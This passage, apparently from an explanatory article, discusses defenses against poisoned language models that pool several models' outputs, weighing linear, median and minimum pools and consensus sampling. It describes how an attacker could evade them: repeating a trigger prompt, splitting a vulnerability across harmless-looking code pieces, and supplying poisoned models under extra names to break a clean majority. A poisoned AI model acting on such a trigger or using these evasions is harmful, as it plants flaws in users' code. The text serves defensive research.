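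Someone who knows a trigger can make X likely much sooner by sending the trigger repeatedly. In the main example, the linear pool outputs X 18.8 percent of the time, so five attempts have a 65 percent chance of producing it at least once. With the median pool, five attempts have a 5 percent chance. If the software always takes the most likely token, repeating a prompt doesn't help, because the prompt produces X either every time or never.

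Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of risk doesn't cover harm that arises over several interactions. For example, a poisoned model could contribute pieces of code that are harmless separately but create a vulnerability together. The clean models might also be likely to produce each piece, so pooling would be unlikely to block it.

### Suppliers who know the rule

Narang and colleagues didn't test suppliers who know the pooling rule and adapt their data to it. Such a supplier might try to make good answers very unlikely under the minimum pool, or use extra names to reach a quorum. It's unclear how far training data alone could push a model in these directions without making it so bad at the task that the developer rejects it.

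In the image experiments by Roux and colleagues, attackers who adapted to the defense eliminated its advantage over a plain mean. The theorems about the median pool, the base-relative minimum and consensus sampling are more reassuring, because their bounds hold whatever probabilities the poisoned models give, so a supplier can't exceed them by knowing the rule. But the median theorem also requires a clean majority, which the supplier could remove by adding poisoned models under enough names.
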